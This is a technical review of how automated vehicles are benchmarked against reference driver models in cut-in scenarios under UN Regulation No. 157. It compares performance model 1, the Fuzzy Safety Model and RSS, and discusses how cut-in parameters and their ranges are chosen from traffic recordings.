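The regulation doesn't explain where these numbers come from. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, refer to a 2022 publication by the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association for some of the background. Software versions of the model also differ in the last, harder braking stage. Olleja and colleagues describe it as constant braking at 7.6 m/s², while Solin (2025), in *Assessing the crash avoidance potential of cut-in crashes*, describes it as automatic emergency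 braking that starts when TTC falls below a threshold.

The 2 s threshold is too short at high speed. To remove a closing speed v, the model must start braking at a TTC of roughly 0.3 s plus v/(2b). Even with a deceleration b of 0.85 g, this exceeds 2 s when the closing speed is above about 100 km/h. Taken literally, the model would then hit a car that had cut in 200 m ahead, because the simulated driver brakes too late. The formula in the main text requires the system to avoid that collision. The threshold probably caused no problems in the original regulation, which only covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and the annex's charts of preventable cut-ins still stop at that speed.

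### The Fuzzy Safety Model

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) developed the second model, which the regulation calls performance model 2, and published its software. Like the first model, it only brakes, but it starts earlier and brakes in proportion to the danger. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "this gap is unsafe" can be partly true, with a value anywhere between 0 and 1.

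The model begins with a lateral check. It treats the other vehicle as a risk if that vehicle is ahead, is slower and is moving towards the test vehicle's path, and if

sideways distance / sideways speed < (gap + both vehicle lengths) / closing speed + 0.1 s

The left side is the time until the other vehicle reaches the test vehicle's path. The right side is the time the test vehicle needs to get completely past, plus a margin of 0.1 s. If the other vehicle arrives later than that, it ends up behind the test vehicle, which doesn't need to brake. Alms and colleagues derived the same boundary, without the margin, for lane changes so slow that the cutting-in car ends up behind.

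The longitudinal check then grades the gap with two metrics. The proactive metric asks whether the test vehicle could stop if the other one braked hard. With u for the test vehicle's speed and w for the other's, it uses two distances:

d_safe = uτ + u²/(2 × 4) − w²/(2 × 7) + 2 m

d_unsafe = uτ + u²/(2 × 6) − w²/(2 × 7)

τ is a reaction time of 0.75 s. The test vehicle brakes comfortably at 4 m/s² or as hard as it can at 6 m/s², while the other vehicle brakes at 7 m/s². The model subtracts a standstill margin of 2 m from the actual gap and compares the result with d_unsafe and d_safe. The metric is 1 below d_unsafe and 0 above d_safe, and falls linearly between them.

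The critical metric asks a more urgent question: will the vehicles collide even if the other one holds its speed? As long as the test vehicle is travelling at a constant speed, the two distances are

d_safe = vτ + v²/(2 × 4)

d_unsafe = vτ + v²/(2 × 6)

The second expression is the regulation's formula for the gap, with a delay of 0.75 s instead of 0.35 s. Once the test vehicle is slowing down, the model allows for the speed it will lose during the next 0.75 s, which shortens both distances.

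The model uses both metrics to set its target deceleration. If the critical metric is 0, the target is 4 m/s² times the proactive metric. If the critical metric is above 0, the target is 4 m/s² plus up to 2 m/s², in proportion to that metric. The model therefore brakes lightly for a distant cut-in and at the full 6 m/s² for a close one. Braking starts 0.75 s after the model first identifies a risk, and the deceleration builds up at 12.65 m/s³.

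### One cut-in, three verdicts

Suppose a test vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h and a car in the next lane at 20 km/h. Both vehicles are 4.3 m long and 1.9 m wide and drive in the middle of lanes 3.5 m wide. The car is 26 m ahead when it starts to move into the test vehicle's lane at a steady sideways speed of 1 m/s. The closing speed is 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s.

| Time | Event | Gap if nobody has braked |
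|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Car starts to move sideways; the Fuzzy Safety Model identifies a risk | 26.0 m |
| 0.38 s | Car leaves the 0.375 m wandering zone | 21.8 m |
| 0.75 s | Fuzzy Safety Model starts to brake | 17.7 m |
| 1.10 s | Tyre crosses the reference line | 13.8 m |
| 1.53 s | Performance model 1 starts to brake | 9.1 m |
| 1.60 s | Car begins to overlap the test vehicle's path | 8.2 m |

Under the formula, the specific duty to avoid the collision applies only if the gap at the reference line is more than 14.2 m. The gap here is 13.8 m, so the duty does not apply.

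Under performance model 1, the gap is 9.1 m when the vehicle starts to brake. The gap shrinks by 6.2 m while the brakes build up force, and the vehicle hits the cutting-in car at a closing speed of about 21 km/h. Avoiding the collision would have required a starting gap of 28.3 m, so the model classifies it as "unpreventable".

The Fuzzy Safety Model detects the danger at once, because the car will reach the test vehicle's path in 1.6 s and the test vehicle would need 3.1 s to get past. The proactive metric is 1, as it is at any gap below 35.4 m. The critical metric rises above 0 about 0.2 s later, when the gap falls below 23.8 m. The model starts braking at 0.75 s and settles at a deceleration of about 4 m/s². If the software recalculates the metrics continuously, the gap shrinks to about half a metre before the speeds match, so the same cut-in now counts as "preventable".

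At this closing speed, performance model 1 is stricter than the formula when the car moves sideways at less than about 0.8 m/s, and more lenient at higher sideways speeds. At 0.5 m/s, for example, the model avoids a collision from a starting gap of 32.5 m, while the formula requires avoidance only from 38.6 m. The model is stricter at low sideways speeds because its simulated driver reacts once the car has drifted 0.375 m, and a slow car takes a long time to get from there to the reference line.

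Alms and colleagues compared the standards over a much wider set of simulated cut-ins, with starting gaps of up to 60 m and sideways speeds of 0.1 to 3 m/s. They adapted the JRC's published software, which also treats the formula as a driver, and counted how often each simulated driver crashed.

| Driver | Collisions, test vehicle at up to 60 km/h | Collisions, 70 to 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Performance model 1 | 25.5% | 26.9% |
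| Regulation formula | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 5.6% | 11.5% |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 5.3% | 10.4% |

The percentages depend on the chosen ranges and do not describe real traffic. For example, most of the sideways speeds in this set were above 0.8 m/s, which puts performance model 1 at a disadvantage. But the gap between the models is large. At lower speeds, more than four times as many of these collisions are unpreventable under the first model as under the second.

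### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The last driver in the table follows a different approach, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed as a formal definition of safe driving. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) doesn't simulate a person. It defines a minimum distance for every moment of the drive and requires a vehicle to respond when it no longer has that distance. In the form that Alms and colleagues give, the minimum gap behind another vehicle is

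(u + τa)²/(2b) + uτ + aτ²/2 − w²/(2B)

The formula assumes the worst case for both vehicles, in which the test vehicle accelerates at a throughout its reaction time τ and then brakes at only b, while the vehicle ahead brakes at B. A similar condition for sideways movement keeps vehicles in neighbouring lanes apart.

When a = 0, this is the Fuzzy Safety Model's proactive distance without its standstill margin. For the cut-in above, the Fuzzy Safety Model's constants (b = 6 and B = 7 m/s²) give a minimum of 33.4 m, so a 26 m gap is too short from the start. The two also produced similar collision rates in the simulations.

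RSS accounts for braking by the cutting-in vehicle, which the regulation's cut-in formula leaves out. It therefore requires a longer distance, and that distance depends heavily on the values someone chooses for how hard the other driver might brake and how long a reaction may take.

### How the models compare with real drivers

Olleja and colleagues tested whether the two models behave like competent and careful drivers by replaying real near-crashes with each model controlling the vehicle.

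The events came from the SHRP2 recordings of US drivers. A search for dangerous cut-ins returned 685 events, only three of them crashes. An earlier project had reviewed 209 of the near-crashes and kept 51, leaving out those at very low speed and those in which the driver was distracted or swerved instead of braking. Olleja and colleagues dropped another 13, mostly because the video was too poor, and reconstructed the remaining 38 by manually marking the other car's position in the video.

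The simulation then removed the human driver's response by holding the car at a constant speed from the moment the real driver's deceleration reached 0.2 m/s² until the model braked. The other car followed its recorded path. Without braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a collision, so only those 24 could test whether a model prevents crashes.

| | Performance model 1 | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
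| Braked earlier than the driver | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference from the driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

Performance model 1 crashed in three of the 24 events that needed a response. Real drivers had avoided all three crashes, although the other car moved sideways unusually fast each time. The model waits until the other car has drifted a fixed distance, then waits another 1.15 s, however abruptly that car moves. People respond faster when a situation is more urgent. The human driver braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane in 63% of the events. The model did so in 35% of the events in which it braked. The model did not brake in four events, all of them harmless. In three of these, the other car sped up, so TTC was above 2 s by the time the model could have braked.

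The Fuzzy Safety Model had no crashes but often braked with little reason. In five events it started braking more than 2 s before the human driver, and in one it responded to a car two lanes away. Its lateral check considers only whether the paths would eventually cross, so a slight drift can make it brake when the possible collision is still several seconds away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model is neither competent nor careful and that the Fuzzy Safety Model may be too careful.

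The model crashed in three of the 24 events, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its crash rate of about 4% to 31%. The comparison also favours the human drivers, because a near-crash is by definition an event in which the driver avoided a crash. Another careful driver in the same 24 situations might have crashed once or twice. The model's late braking is harder to dismiss. It appeared in 27 of the 34 events in which the model braked, and the original search found so few crashes that selection can't have removed many late-braking drivers. The remaining drivers weren't an elite group either, since two thirds of them were under 35.

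Unlike the near-crashes, the 48 reconstructed cut-in crashes in Solin's master's thesis, taken from Volvo Cars' accident database, are all cases in which the human driver failed to avoid a collision. In 13 of them, the cutting-in car was completely ahead at the start and the front of the following car hit it. Performance model 1 avoided five of these 13. For the Fuzzy Safety Model, Solin excluded two cases in which it braked more than a second before the cut-in began, and it avoided nine of the other 11. So even Performance model 1 outperforms some real drivers, though the thesis doesn't say how many of those drivers were attentive. The samples are too small to give precise rates, but the Fuzzy Safety Model did better than Performance model 1, as it did in the near-crashes.

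Neither model avoided any of the other 35 crashes. In these the cutting-in car was at least partly alongside when it moved over, or the impact was not at the front of the following car. Both models respond only to a car ahead, and there is no gap to enter into the regulation's formula. An idealised driver that braked at 1 g from the first sign of the lane change avoided 26 of the 35. No real driver could match that, because Solin marked the first signs by hand, knowing what followed, but braking could still have prevented at least some of these crashes. The regulation's models offer no useful standard for this kind of crash, which made up nearly three quarters of the sample.

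### Adding an evasive lane change

Real drivers can steer as well as brake. Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on the Fuzzy Safety Model, added an evasive lane change to one of the regulation's reference models. The extended model avoided more collisions and so set a more demanding benchmark, especially where the speed difference was large.

Simple mechanics explain the pattern. A car with a constant sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 s to move 2 m sideways, whatever the closing speed. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs a TTC of 0.46 s to avoid a collision at a closing speed of 20 km/h, 1.4 s at 60 km/h and 2.8 s at 120 km/h. Braking therefore needs less time than steering at closing speeds below about 40 km/h, and more time above that.

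A vehicle can swerve only if there is free space to the side, and swerving can turn one collision into another. An authority that included steering in its benchmark by using the extended model would have to describe the traffic in the neighbouring lanes for every case, which the formula and the existing models don't need. It would also hold systems that can only brake responsible for collisions they cannot avoid. However, some careful drivers do swerve. The project that selected the SHRP2 near-crashes had to exclude drivers who did, because the regulation's models could not be compared with them.

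### Does a benchmark have to drive like a person?

One defence of the models is that they are meant to set a minimum standard, not to imitate human drivers. An authority needs a standard that any laboratory can calculate with the same result, and a crude model with fixed constants provides that better than a realistic one. On this view, it does no harm if the automated system brakes half a second earlier or later than a human would, as long as it avoids the collision.

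The regulation's wording supports this view. It states that a system may be able to prevent some collisions that are "unpreventable" by human standards, and its general duty covers any collision the system can safely avoid. On that reading, a system must at least match the models, but matching them may not be enough. Alms and colleagues note that even a simple real system could outperform some of what the regulation requires. They could not tell whether this was an oversight or a deliberate choice that lets manufacturers claim to exceed the standard.

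The argument works only if the minimum standard is at least as high as a careful driver's performance. Performance model 1 seems to fall short of that for fast lane changes. If a collision is unpreventable under the model but attentive people routinely avoid it, a system could meet the benchmark and still be worse than those people in the situations where quick reactions matter most.

The same defence works better for the Fuzzy Safety Model. The regulation uses the model to classify collisions and doesn't require any system to copy its braking. This answers Olleja and colleagues' concern that a system which braked whenever the model does would annoy its passengers and surprise the traffic behind. Their stronger objection is that the model can make the benchmark stricter than the human standard it is meant to express. Suppose a car wobbles in its lane and then, two seconds later, swerves into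 the next one. The model has already slowed down because of the wobble and avoids the crash, so the crash counts as preventable, although a careful driver would have ignored the wobble and been hit. This strictness is a real disadvantage for manufacturers, but it errs on the side of safety.

The regulation lets an authority take guidance from either model and doesn't specify which takes precedence when their results differ. If a system hit the car in the 26 m example, one authority could excuse the collision by citing performance model 1, and another could refuse approval by citing the Fuzzy Safety Model.

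## Reducing a cut-in to a few parameters

*Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (Putze, de Graaff and colleagues, 2026) describes a vehicle's trajectory with six numbers at each time step: position, speed and acceleration, each along two axes. A cut-in with two vehicles, recorded ten times a second for ten seconds, therefore produces 1,200 numbers. That is too many to vary one by one, so testers choose a few parameters to represent the whole manoeuvre before they set any ranges or steps. Everything else stays the same in every case or follows a fixed rule.

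### Range and range rate

The shortest description in common use has two parameters, the range and range rate at the moment of the cut-in. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* (2019) uses this pair, as most earlier studies did. *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024) does too, with a range of 0 to 90 m and a range rate of −20 to 10 m/s. A positive range rate means the gap is opening.

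The 2019 study assumes that the cutting-in vehicle holds its speed afterwards, and it fixes the road conditions in advance. Under those assumptions, the gap R and the closing speed Δv describe much of the cut-in. The deceleration the test vehicle needs, Δv²/(2R), depends on these two values but not on either vehicle's own speed. At the same gap, a test vehicle travelling at 30 m/s behind a car at 25 m/s needs the same braking as one travelling at 10 m/s behind a car at 5 m/s.

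Range and range rate are not enough to describe a cut-in if the other driver brakes. In the first worked example, a car doing 25 m/s reaches the lane marking 20 m ahead of a test vehicle doing 30 m/s, which responds after one second and needs to brake at only 0.8 m/s². If the car's driver brakes for a queue at 4 m/s² for two seconds, slowing to 17 m/s, the test vehicle has to brake at 5.6 m/s², which would count as an imminent collision risk under Regulation No. 157. Both cut-ins have a range of 20 m and a range rate of −5 m/s, so they are the same case in a grid of those two parameters.

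The two parameters also don't describe how the other car moves sideways. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has to move 0.8 m to reach the marking. This takes 1.6 s at a sideways speed of 0.5 m/s and about 0.5 s at 1.5 m/s, so the test vehicle can have over a second more warning in one cut-in than in another with the same two parameter values.

It also matters when the two numbers are measured. In the Waymo event that Alhuraish and colleagues replayed, the other car was still pulling away at the start of its lane change, so measurements taken then would make the event look harmless.

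### The list in Regulation No. 157

The United Nations text has a much longer list. One table in its annex on critical scenarios names 20 parameters for the cut-in, the cut-out and braking by the vehicle ahead. Four of them describe a third vehicle, which matters in a cut-out. The other 16 can all apply to a cut-in:

- the starting speeds of both vehicles;
- the lengthwise and sideways distances between them;
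- the width and length of the cutting-in vehicle;
- its sideways speed;
- its maximum deceleration and how quickly that deceleration builds up;
- the number of lanes, lane width, gradient, surface condition and lane markings;
- the lighting and the weather.

Engineers may add other parameters, such as road curvature. The table gives no values or ranges, and some entries would need several numbers each. "Weather", for example, covers the amount, type and intensity of wind, rain and snow.

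The reference driver models in the same annex use only part of this list and have no input for lighting or weather. If a tester adds rain to a case, the test vehicle may need longer to stop, but unless someone adapts the model, it still classifies the collision as if the road were dry.

Simulations of the regulation's cut-in usually need far fewer parameters. De Gelder and Op den Camp used only the two vehicles' speeds, the sideways speed and the starting gap. The cutting-in vehicle crosses a 3.5 m lane at constant forward and sideways speeds. Their version includes the warning time missing from the two-number form, but it can't represent a cutting-in driver who brakes for a queue. The regulation's track tests, however, must include cutting-in vehicles that slow down.

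### The path and the speed afterwards

Other descriptions replace the sideways speed with the duration of the lane change. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) varies the starting gap, the cutting-in vehicle's speed and the duration. It fixes the test vehicle's starting speed and the manoeuvre's start time.

The duration of a lane change does not determine the shape of its path. de Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment*, tried describing the cut-in with five parameters. The sideways position follows part of a sine wave, so the car starts and finishes its lane change gently. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a sigmoid, a similar S-shaped curve, and divides the manoeuvre into phases before, during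 and after the lane change. The cutting-in vehicle can already be changing speed in the first phase, and it can hold its speed, brake or accelerate in the last. The paper includes the last phase because the other car's speed after the lane change affects how long the test vehicle remains at risk.

| Description | What testers vary | What stays fixed or follows a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers | Range and range rate | Constant speed after the cut-in; road conditions; no parameter for sideways movement |
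| Gap, speed and duration | Starting gap, cutting-in vehicle's speed, duration of the lane change | Test vehicle's starting speed; start time |
| Regulation No. 157, as simulated | Both speeds, sideways speed, starting gap | Constant speed of the cutting-in vehicle, both along and across the road |
| Five numbers | Both speeds, starting distances along and across the road, duration | Constant speed of the cutting-in vehicle; sine-shaped path |
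| Three phases | Movement before, during and after the lane change | Sigmoid path |

The exact curve probably matters less than whether the lane change is gradual. In performance model 1, the driver notices a lane change once the other car has drifted 0.375 m. If the full lane change covers 3.5 m in five seconds, the car reaches the lane marking 0.61 s later with a constant sideways speed and 0.53 s later with a sine-shaped path. At a closing speed of 40 km/h, that 0.08 s difference amounts to less than a metre. If the simulated car jumps straight into the lane, the driver gets no warning before it enters.

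For all of these forms, an engineer first guesses what matters. In *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data*, Karunakaran, Berrio and colleagues (2022) looked for parameters that adequately model recorded lane changes. They then changed a few of the values slightly to create new scenarios and measured the risk of each with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

### Deriving the parameters from recordings

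Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard method of matrix algebra that finds the main patterns in a set of data. De Gelder, Hof and colleagues used it to derive parameters from 289 cut-ins, which they found in 63 hours of driving by 20 people along a set route, mostly on motorways. The method works as follows:

1. Sample the cutting-in vehicle's speed and sideways position at 50 evenly spaced instants. Add the duration, the test vehicle's starting speed and the starting distance between the vehicles. Each cut-in is now a column of 103 numbers.
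2. Divide each number by its standard deviation across all the cut-ins, so that metres and seconds become comparable. Divide the sampled values by a further √50, so that a whole curve counts as much as a single number such as the duration.
3. Subtract the average cut-in, μ, from each column and place the columns side by side in a matrix X.
4. Factorise the matrix as X = UΣVᵀ. Each column of U is a pattern, a typical way in which cut-ins depart from the average. The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which show how much each pattern contributes, with the largest first.
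5. Keep only the first d patterns. Each cut-in is then approximately μ + c₁u₁ + … + c_d u_d, where u₁ to u_d are the patterns and c₁ to c_d are the cut-in's own coefficients.

The d coefficients replace the 103 numbers and, combined with the average and the patterns, give an approximation of the original cut-in. To measure the share of the variation between cut-ins that the coefficients preserve, the researchers divided σ₁² + … + σ_d² by the sum of all the squared singular values.

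| Coefficients kept | Variation preserved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36.9% |
| 2 | 63.3% |
| 3 | 84.5% |
| 4 | 94.1% |
| 5 | 96.9% |
| 6 | 99.0% |

Fine detail disappears first. When de Gelder and colleagues applied the method to vehicles braking ahead of the test vehicle, the approximations kept the average deceleration and the duration but smoothed the speed curve. In a cut-in, brief braking could be lost in the same way. The percentages also describe the whole collection, which is mostly ordinary driving, so 94% doesn't guarantee a good approximation of a cut-in that nearly ended in a crash.

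As a second way to choose the number of coefficients, the researchers generated 10,000 artificial cut-ins from 231 of the recorded ones and compared them with the 58 they had held back. Their score uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The score also penalises artificial cut-ins that resemble the 231 more closely than the 58. Lower scores are better. Three coefficients did best, with 1.30, while the five-number form with the sine-shaped path scored 1.70. Changing the assumptions about how the parameters are distributed moved either score by only a few hundredths, so the choice of parameters mattered far more.

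This comparison somewhat favours SVD, because the score measures distances between the same scaled sets of 103 numbers whose variation SVD is designed to preserve. A hand-picked form could reproduce the curves less well and still correctly predict whether a test vehicle crashes.

Coefficients are also hard to interpret. In the braking example, raising the first coefficient by one shortens the manoeuvre by 1.5 s, lowers the leading vehicle's starting speed by 15 km/h and lengthens the time gap by 0.28 s. A regulator could hardly write a requirement in these units, and a test driver would have to convert it back into speeds and distances before following it.

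### How simplification changes the verdict

De Gelder and Op den Camp tested the reductions by checking whether a simulated driver that fails in a recorded cut-in also fails in the simplified version.

The researchers started with the 362 cut-ins from German drone recordings in which the other car was slower and close ahead. None of the recordings contained a collision or near-collision, so simulating only the recorded gaps would have produced no crashes. They therefore ran each cut-in with ten starting headways, from 2 s down to 0.2 s, with the other car moving as recorded. This gave 3,620 runs for each of four simulated drivers: the regulation's formula used as a driver model, performance model 1, the Fuzzy Safety Model and RSS.

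Every run was judged by three separate criteria. A driver failed the first by colliding, the second by letting the time to collision (TTC) fall to 1 s or less, and the third by reaching a brake threat number of 0.8 or more. The brake threat number compares the braking a driver needs with the braking available. It is 0 when there is no threat and above 1 when braking can no longer prevent a collision.

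| Simulated driver | Collisions | TTC failures | Brake threat failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation formula | 349 | 2,249 | 2,481 |
| Performance model 1 | 538 | 457 | 677 |
| RSS | 266 | 157 | 329 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 387 | 205 | 476 |

Three of the drivers have more collisions than TTC failures because the other car sometimes hit the test vehicle from the side. In those runs the other car was never in front, so the simulation never calculated a TTC. The formula fails the other two criteria in well over half the runs because it brakes only when TTC reaches its limit.

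The researchers then repeated the runs with seven simplified versions of each cut-in:

| Simplified version | Numbers kept, besides the starting headway |
|---|---|
| Regulation form | Both vehicles' speeds and the sideways speed |
| Regulation form with acceleration | The same, plus the other car's average acceleration or deceleration |
| Instant lane change | Both vehicles' speeds |
| Instant lane change with acceleration | Both speeds, plus the average acceleration or deceleration |
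| SVD, in three versions | Three, four or five coefficients |

The instant lane change can almost be described by two numbers, the range and the range rate. The headway and the two vehicles' speeds determine both, and the only extra information is the test vehicle's own speed.

For each version they calculated recall and precision. *Recall* is the share of failures in the recorded cut-ins that also occur in the simplified ones. *Precision* is the share of failures in the simplified cut-ins that also occur in the recorded ones. The F1 score combines them as 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision). For example, if a driver fails 100 recorded runs and 150 simplified runs, and 90 runs are failed in both forms, recall is 0.9, precision is 0.6 and F1 is 0.72.

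Seven versions, four drivers and three criteria give 84 F1 scores. The paper shows them in a plot without printing the values, so its findings are mainly about which versions did better:

- Four or five SVD coefficients generally gave the best scores.
- Adding the other car's average acceleration to the regulation form improved the scores.
- Making the lane change instant generally made them much worse. The simulated driver had less time to react, so it failed many runs that it had passed with the recorded movement.
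- The TTC and brake threat results for the regulation formula were an exception. They depended so strongly on the other car's acceleration that the two versions that included it did best, even with an instant lane change.

Three coefficients gave the most realistic collection of cut-ins in the 2022 study, but in these results four or five were generally better at reproducing failures. The two studies used different recordings, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Still, the results support the researchers' own point that a realism score doesn't account for how a reduction affects the simulated outcome.

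How serious a false failure is depends on what the simulated driver represents. De Gelder and Op den Camp suggest that recall alone might be enough for safety purposes, although a safe system would sometimes fail. That makes sense if the simulated driver represents the system under test. But if it is the regulation's reference driver and crashes because the lane change is modelled as instant, the case counts as "unpreventable", and the automated system is excused from a collision that a careful driver would have avoided.

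The same simplification, an instant lane change, can also hide failures when the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one. In that scenario, the simplified runs missed so many failures that the F1 scores for RSS and the Fuzzy Safety Model fell almost to zero. Engineers therefore can't assume that an instant lane change always makes a test stricter.

De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend amending the regulation so that anyone who compares a system with a reference driver must also justify the scenario parameters. The justification should consider the system, the type of scenario and the pass criterion. Their evidence supports this recommendation, since the verdicts changed with all three, but it is a weaker guide to which parameters to use. The 3,620 runs came from only 362 recorded manoeuvres, all on German motorways, and the driver models were simple formulas with perfect perception.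 A real system might also respond to indicators, rain or the shape of the other vehicle, which none of the seven versions include.

### The cost of more parameters

Each added parameter removes an assumption but multiplies the number of cases in a test grid. The 2025 study that varies gap, speed and duration used 30 values of each, or 27,000 simulations, to map the dangerous cases. A fourth parameter with 30 values would raise that to 810,000. Using just two values for each of the 103 numbers from the SVD study would give about 10³¹ cases. More parameters also make it harder to estimate how often each combination occurs in traffic. For both reasons, de Gelder and Op den Camp accept that a simpler form is sometimes preferable, even with a lower F1 score.

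Some recent work describes cut-ins in much more detail. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses a neural network to compress each of about 177,000 cut-in recordings into 64 numbers. The recordings are 10 to 15 seconds long and include up to 128 road users. Recordings with similar numbers show similar traffic, such as slow cut-ins at close range. The numbers are useful for finding or comparing events, but they aren't used to build a grid, and 64 dimensions would be far too many for one.

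Putze and colleagues replace parameters with constraints. A constraint might require the test vehicle to be slower than the other car for ten seconds and at least as fast for the next ten. A solver then searches for trajectories that satisfy all the constraints, so testers don't have to assume in advance that the path is a sine wave or that the speed is constant. But without parameters, testers can't work through evenly spaced values, and the solver could return many near-copies of one manoeuvre. The researchers therefore developed measures of how varied a set of trajectories is.

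Even a detailed description of the other car's movement doesn't specify whether its driver reacts to the test vehicle. Glasmacher, Sonntag and Eckstein (2025) raised the issue of different degrees of reactivity in *Comparison of Parametrization Approaches for Scenario-Based Testing*, a follow-up to de Gelder and Op den Camp's comparison. A real driver may abandon a lane change if the test vehicle closes the gap, but a car on a recorded path continues regardless. When such reactions are possible, de Gelder, Hof and colleagues suggest using a driver model for the other car and treating the model's settings as scenario parameters, which adds dimensions.

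A safeguard that takes less work is to keep the small set of parameters and also replay some complete recordings, as de Gelder and Op den Camp recommend. If the two kinds of run start to give different results, the parameters no longer suit the system. This could happen after a software update if, for example, the new version begins to brake when a car drifts within its own lane, a movement that a grid of range and range rate can't represent.

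## Setting parameter ranges from traffic data

After choosing the parameters of a cut-in, engineers have to set a range for each one. A minimum gap of 10 m leaves out the hardest cut-ins, while a minimum of 1 m includes many cases where no driver could avoid a collision. Recordings of ordinary traffic let engineers base these limits on how often each kind of cut-in occurs.

### From recordings to ranges

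The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) sets out a procedure for Japanese motorways:

1. Instrumented cars and fixed cameras record the traffic. Engineers convert each vehicle's position into distances along and across the road, so that a bend doesn't look like a lane change.
2. Software searches the recordings for cut-ins. The other vehicle must move over from the next lane, be slower than the vehicle behind and be at most 100 m ahead of it, with nobody in between. Its sideways speed must rise steadily from zero and return to zero.
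3. The software reduces each cut-in to a few numbers: both speeds and the gap at the start, and the highest sideways speed.
4. Engineers fit an exposure distribution to these numbers.
5. They choose a threshold. Combinations of values that are more probable than the threshold count as reasonably foreseeable.

The fourth step depends on which parameters vary together. In the Japanese data, the largest speed difference depends on the speed of the vehicle behind, and the speed difference is correlated with the gap, so these parameters need a joint distribution. Sideways speed is only weakly related to the others, so the association estimates its distribution separately and multiplies the probabilities.

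Engineers also have to choose the shape of the distribution. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, describes some studies that assume every value in a range is equally likely, and others that fit a sum of bell curves, which preserves the correlations between parameters. In *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) use kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve over every recorded cut-in and adds the curves up. This method needs no assumption about the overall shape, but because a bell curve never reaches zero, it gives some probability to impossible values such as a negative gap. They avoid this by fitting the logarithm of the gap.

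Other impossible combinations appear only when engineers combine the ranges. An example in the Japanese framework varies both vehicles' speeds from 40 to 130 km/h in steps of 10 km/h, and TTC from 1 to 3 s. In 55 of the 100 speed pairs, the cutting-in vehicle is at least as fast as the test vehicle, so TTC is undefined. Engineers have to remove these pairs or describe them by the gap instead.

### How the detection rule changes the range

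Take the earlier cut-in in which a car 26 m ahead moves over at 1 m/s while the gap closes at 40 km/h. If nobody brakes, the recorded gap depends on when the software measures it:

| Moment of measurement | Gap |
|---|---|
| The car starts to move sideways | 26.0 m |
| Its side reaches the lane marking | 17.1 m |
| Its centre crosses the lane marking | 6.6 m |

The Japanese procedure measures at the start of the manoeuvre, while Alhuraish and colleagues measure after the car's centre has crossed the lane marking. A range is usable only with its own reference point. A tester who used the 26 m gap from the first row at the lane marking would run a much easier case.

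The gap recorded at the start of a lane change depends on how that start is defined. Kerber, Wagner and colleagues (2020), in *Clustering of the Scenario Space for the Assessment of Automated Driving*, find the moment when a vehicle's lane number changes, then step backwards until its sideways speed is almost zero. If a car crosses a 3.5 m lane in five seconds on a sine-shaped path, raising the threshold for "almost zero" from 0.03 to 0.3 m/s makes the lane change start 0.4 s later. At a closing speed of 40 km/h, this shortens the recorded gap by 4.4 m. However, a very low threshold can include ordinary wandering before the manoeuvre.

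The distance limit used in the search also limits the gaps that can be recorded. Alhuraish and colleagues' software accepts a cut-in only if the other car's front bumper is within 25 m. For a car 4.5 m long, the recorded gap therefore cannot exceed about 20 m, even if drivers leave larger gaps.

Filtering cut-ins by speed before setting a range can change how many dangerous ones a range labelled "99%" excludes. De Gelder and Op den Camp found 2,992 cut-ins in the German drone recordings, of which only 362 involved a clearly slower car close ahead. If engineers discard the most extreme 1% of all the cut-ins, they lose 30. If all 30 are among the 362 dangerous ones, the range excludes 8% of that group. If engineers filter first and then discard 1%, they lose only three or four.

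### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

Regulation No. 157 doesn't specify how rare a cut-in must be before it stops being "reasonably foreseeable". SAKURA, a project of Japan's economics ministry, treats the term as a statistical boundary. *Narrowing down edge cases* (Antona-Makoshi and Taniguchi, 2021) shows boundaries for relative speed, distance and sideways speed that enclose 99%, 99.7% and 99.999% of cut-ins.

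De Gelder and Op den Camp use an occurrence rate instead. They look for a range that satisfies

λ(1 − P) = ε

where λ is the number of cut-ins per hour, P is the probability that a cut-in falls inside the range, and ε is the number per hour allowed to fall outside. Their recordings contain 297 cut-ins in 63 hours, so λ is 4.71. If ε is 0.1 per hour, the range must contain 97.9% of cut-ins.

The same λ shows what the Japanese percentages would mean on the road:

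| Share of cut-ins inside the range | One cut-in outside it every |
|---|---|
| 99% | 21 hours |
| 99.7% | 71 hours |
| 99.999% | 21,000 hours |

A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving two hours a day, would meet 94 cut-ins a day outside the 99% range, but one every 11 days outside the 99.999% range. An hourly rate has the advantage that harmless cut-ins don't dilute it. If a stricter search finds fewer harmless cut-ins, λ and the required percentage both fall, so the same number of cut-ins stays outside the range.

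Neither method determines how much risk is acceptable. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association bases the threshold on considerations such as social acceptability. De Gelder and Op den Camp used rates of 0.1 and 0.01 per hour for illustration and suggested a much lower rate for large-scale deployment.

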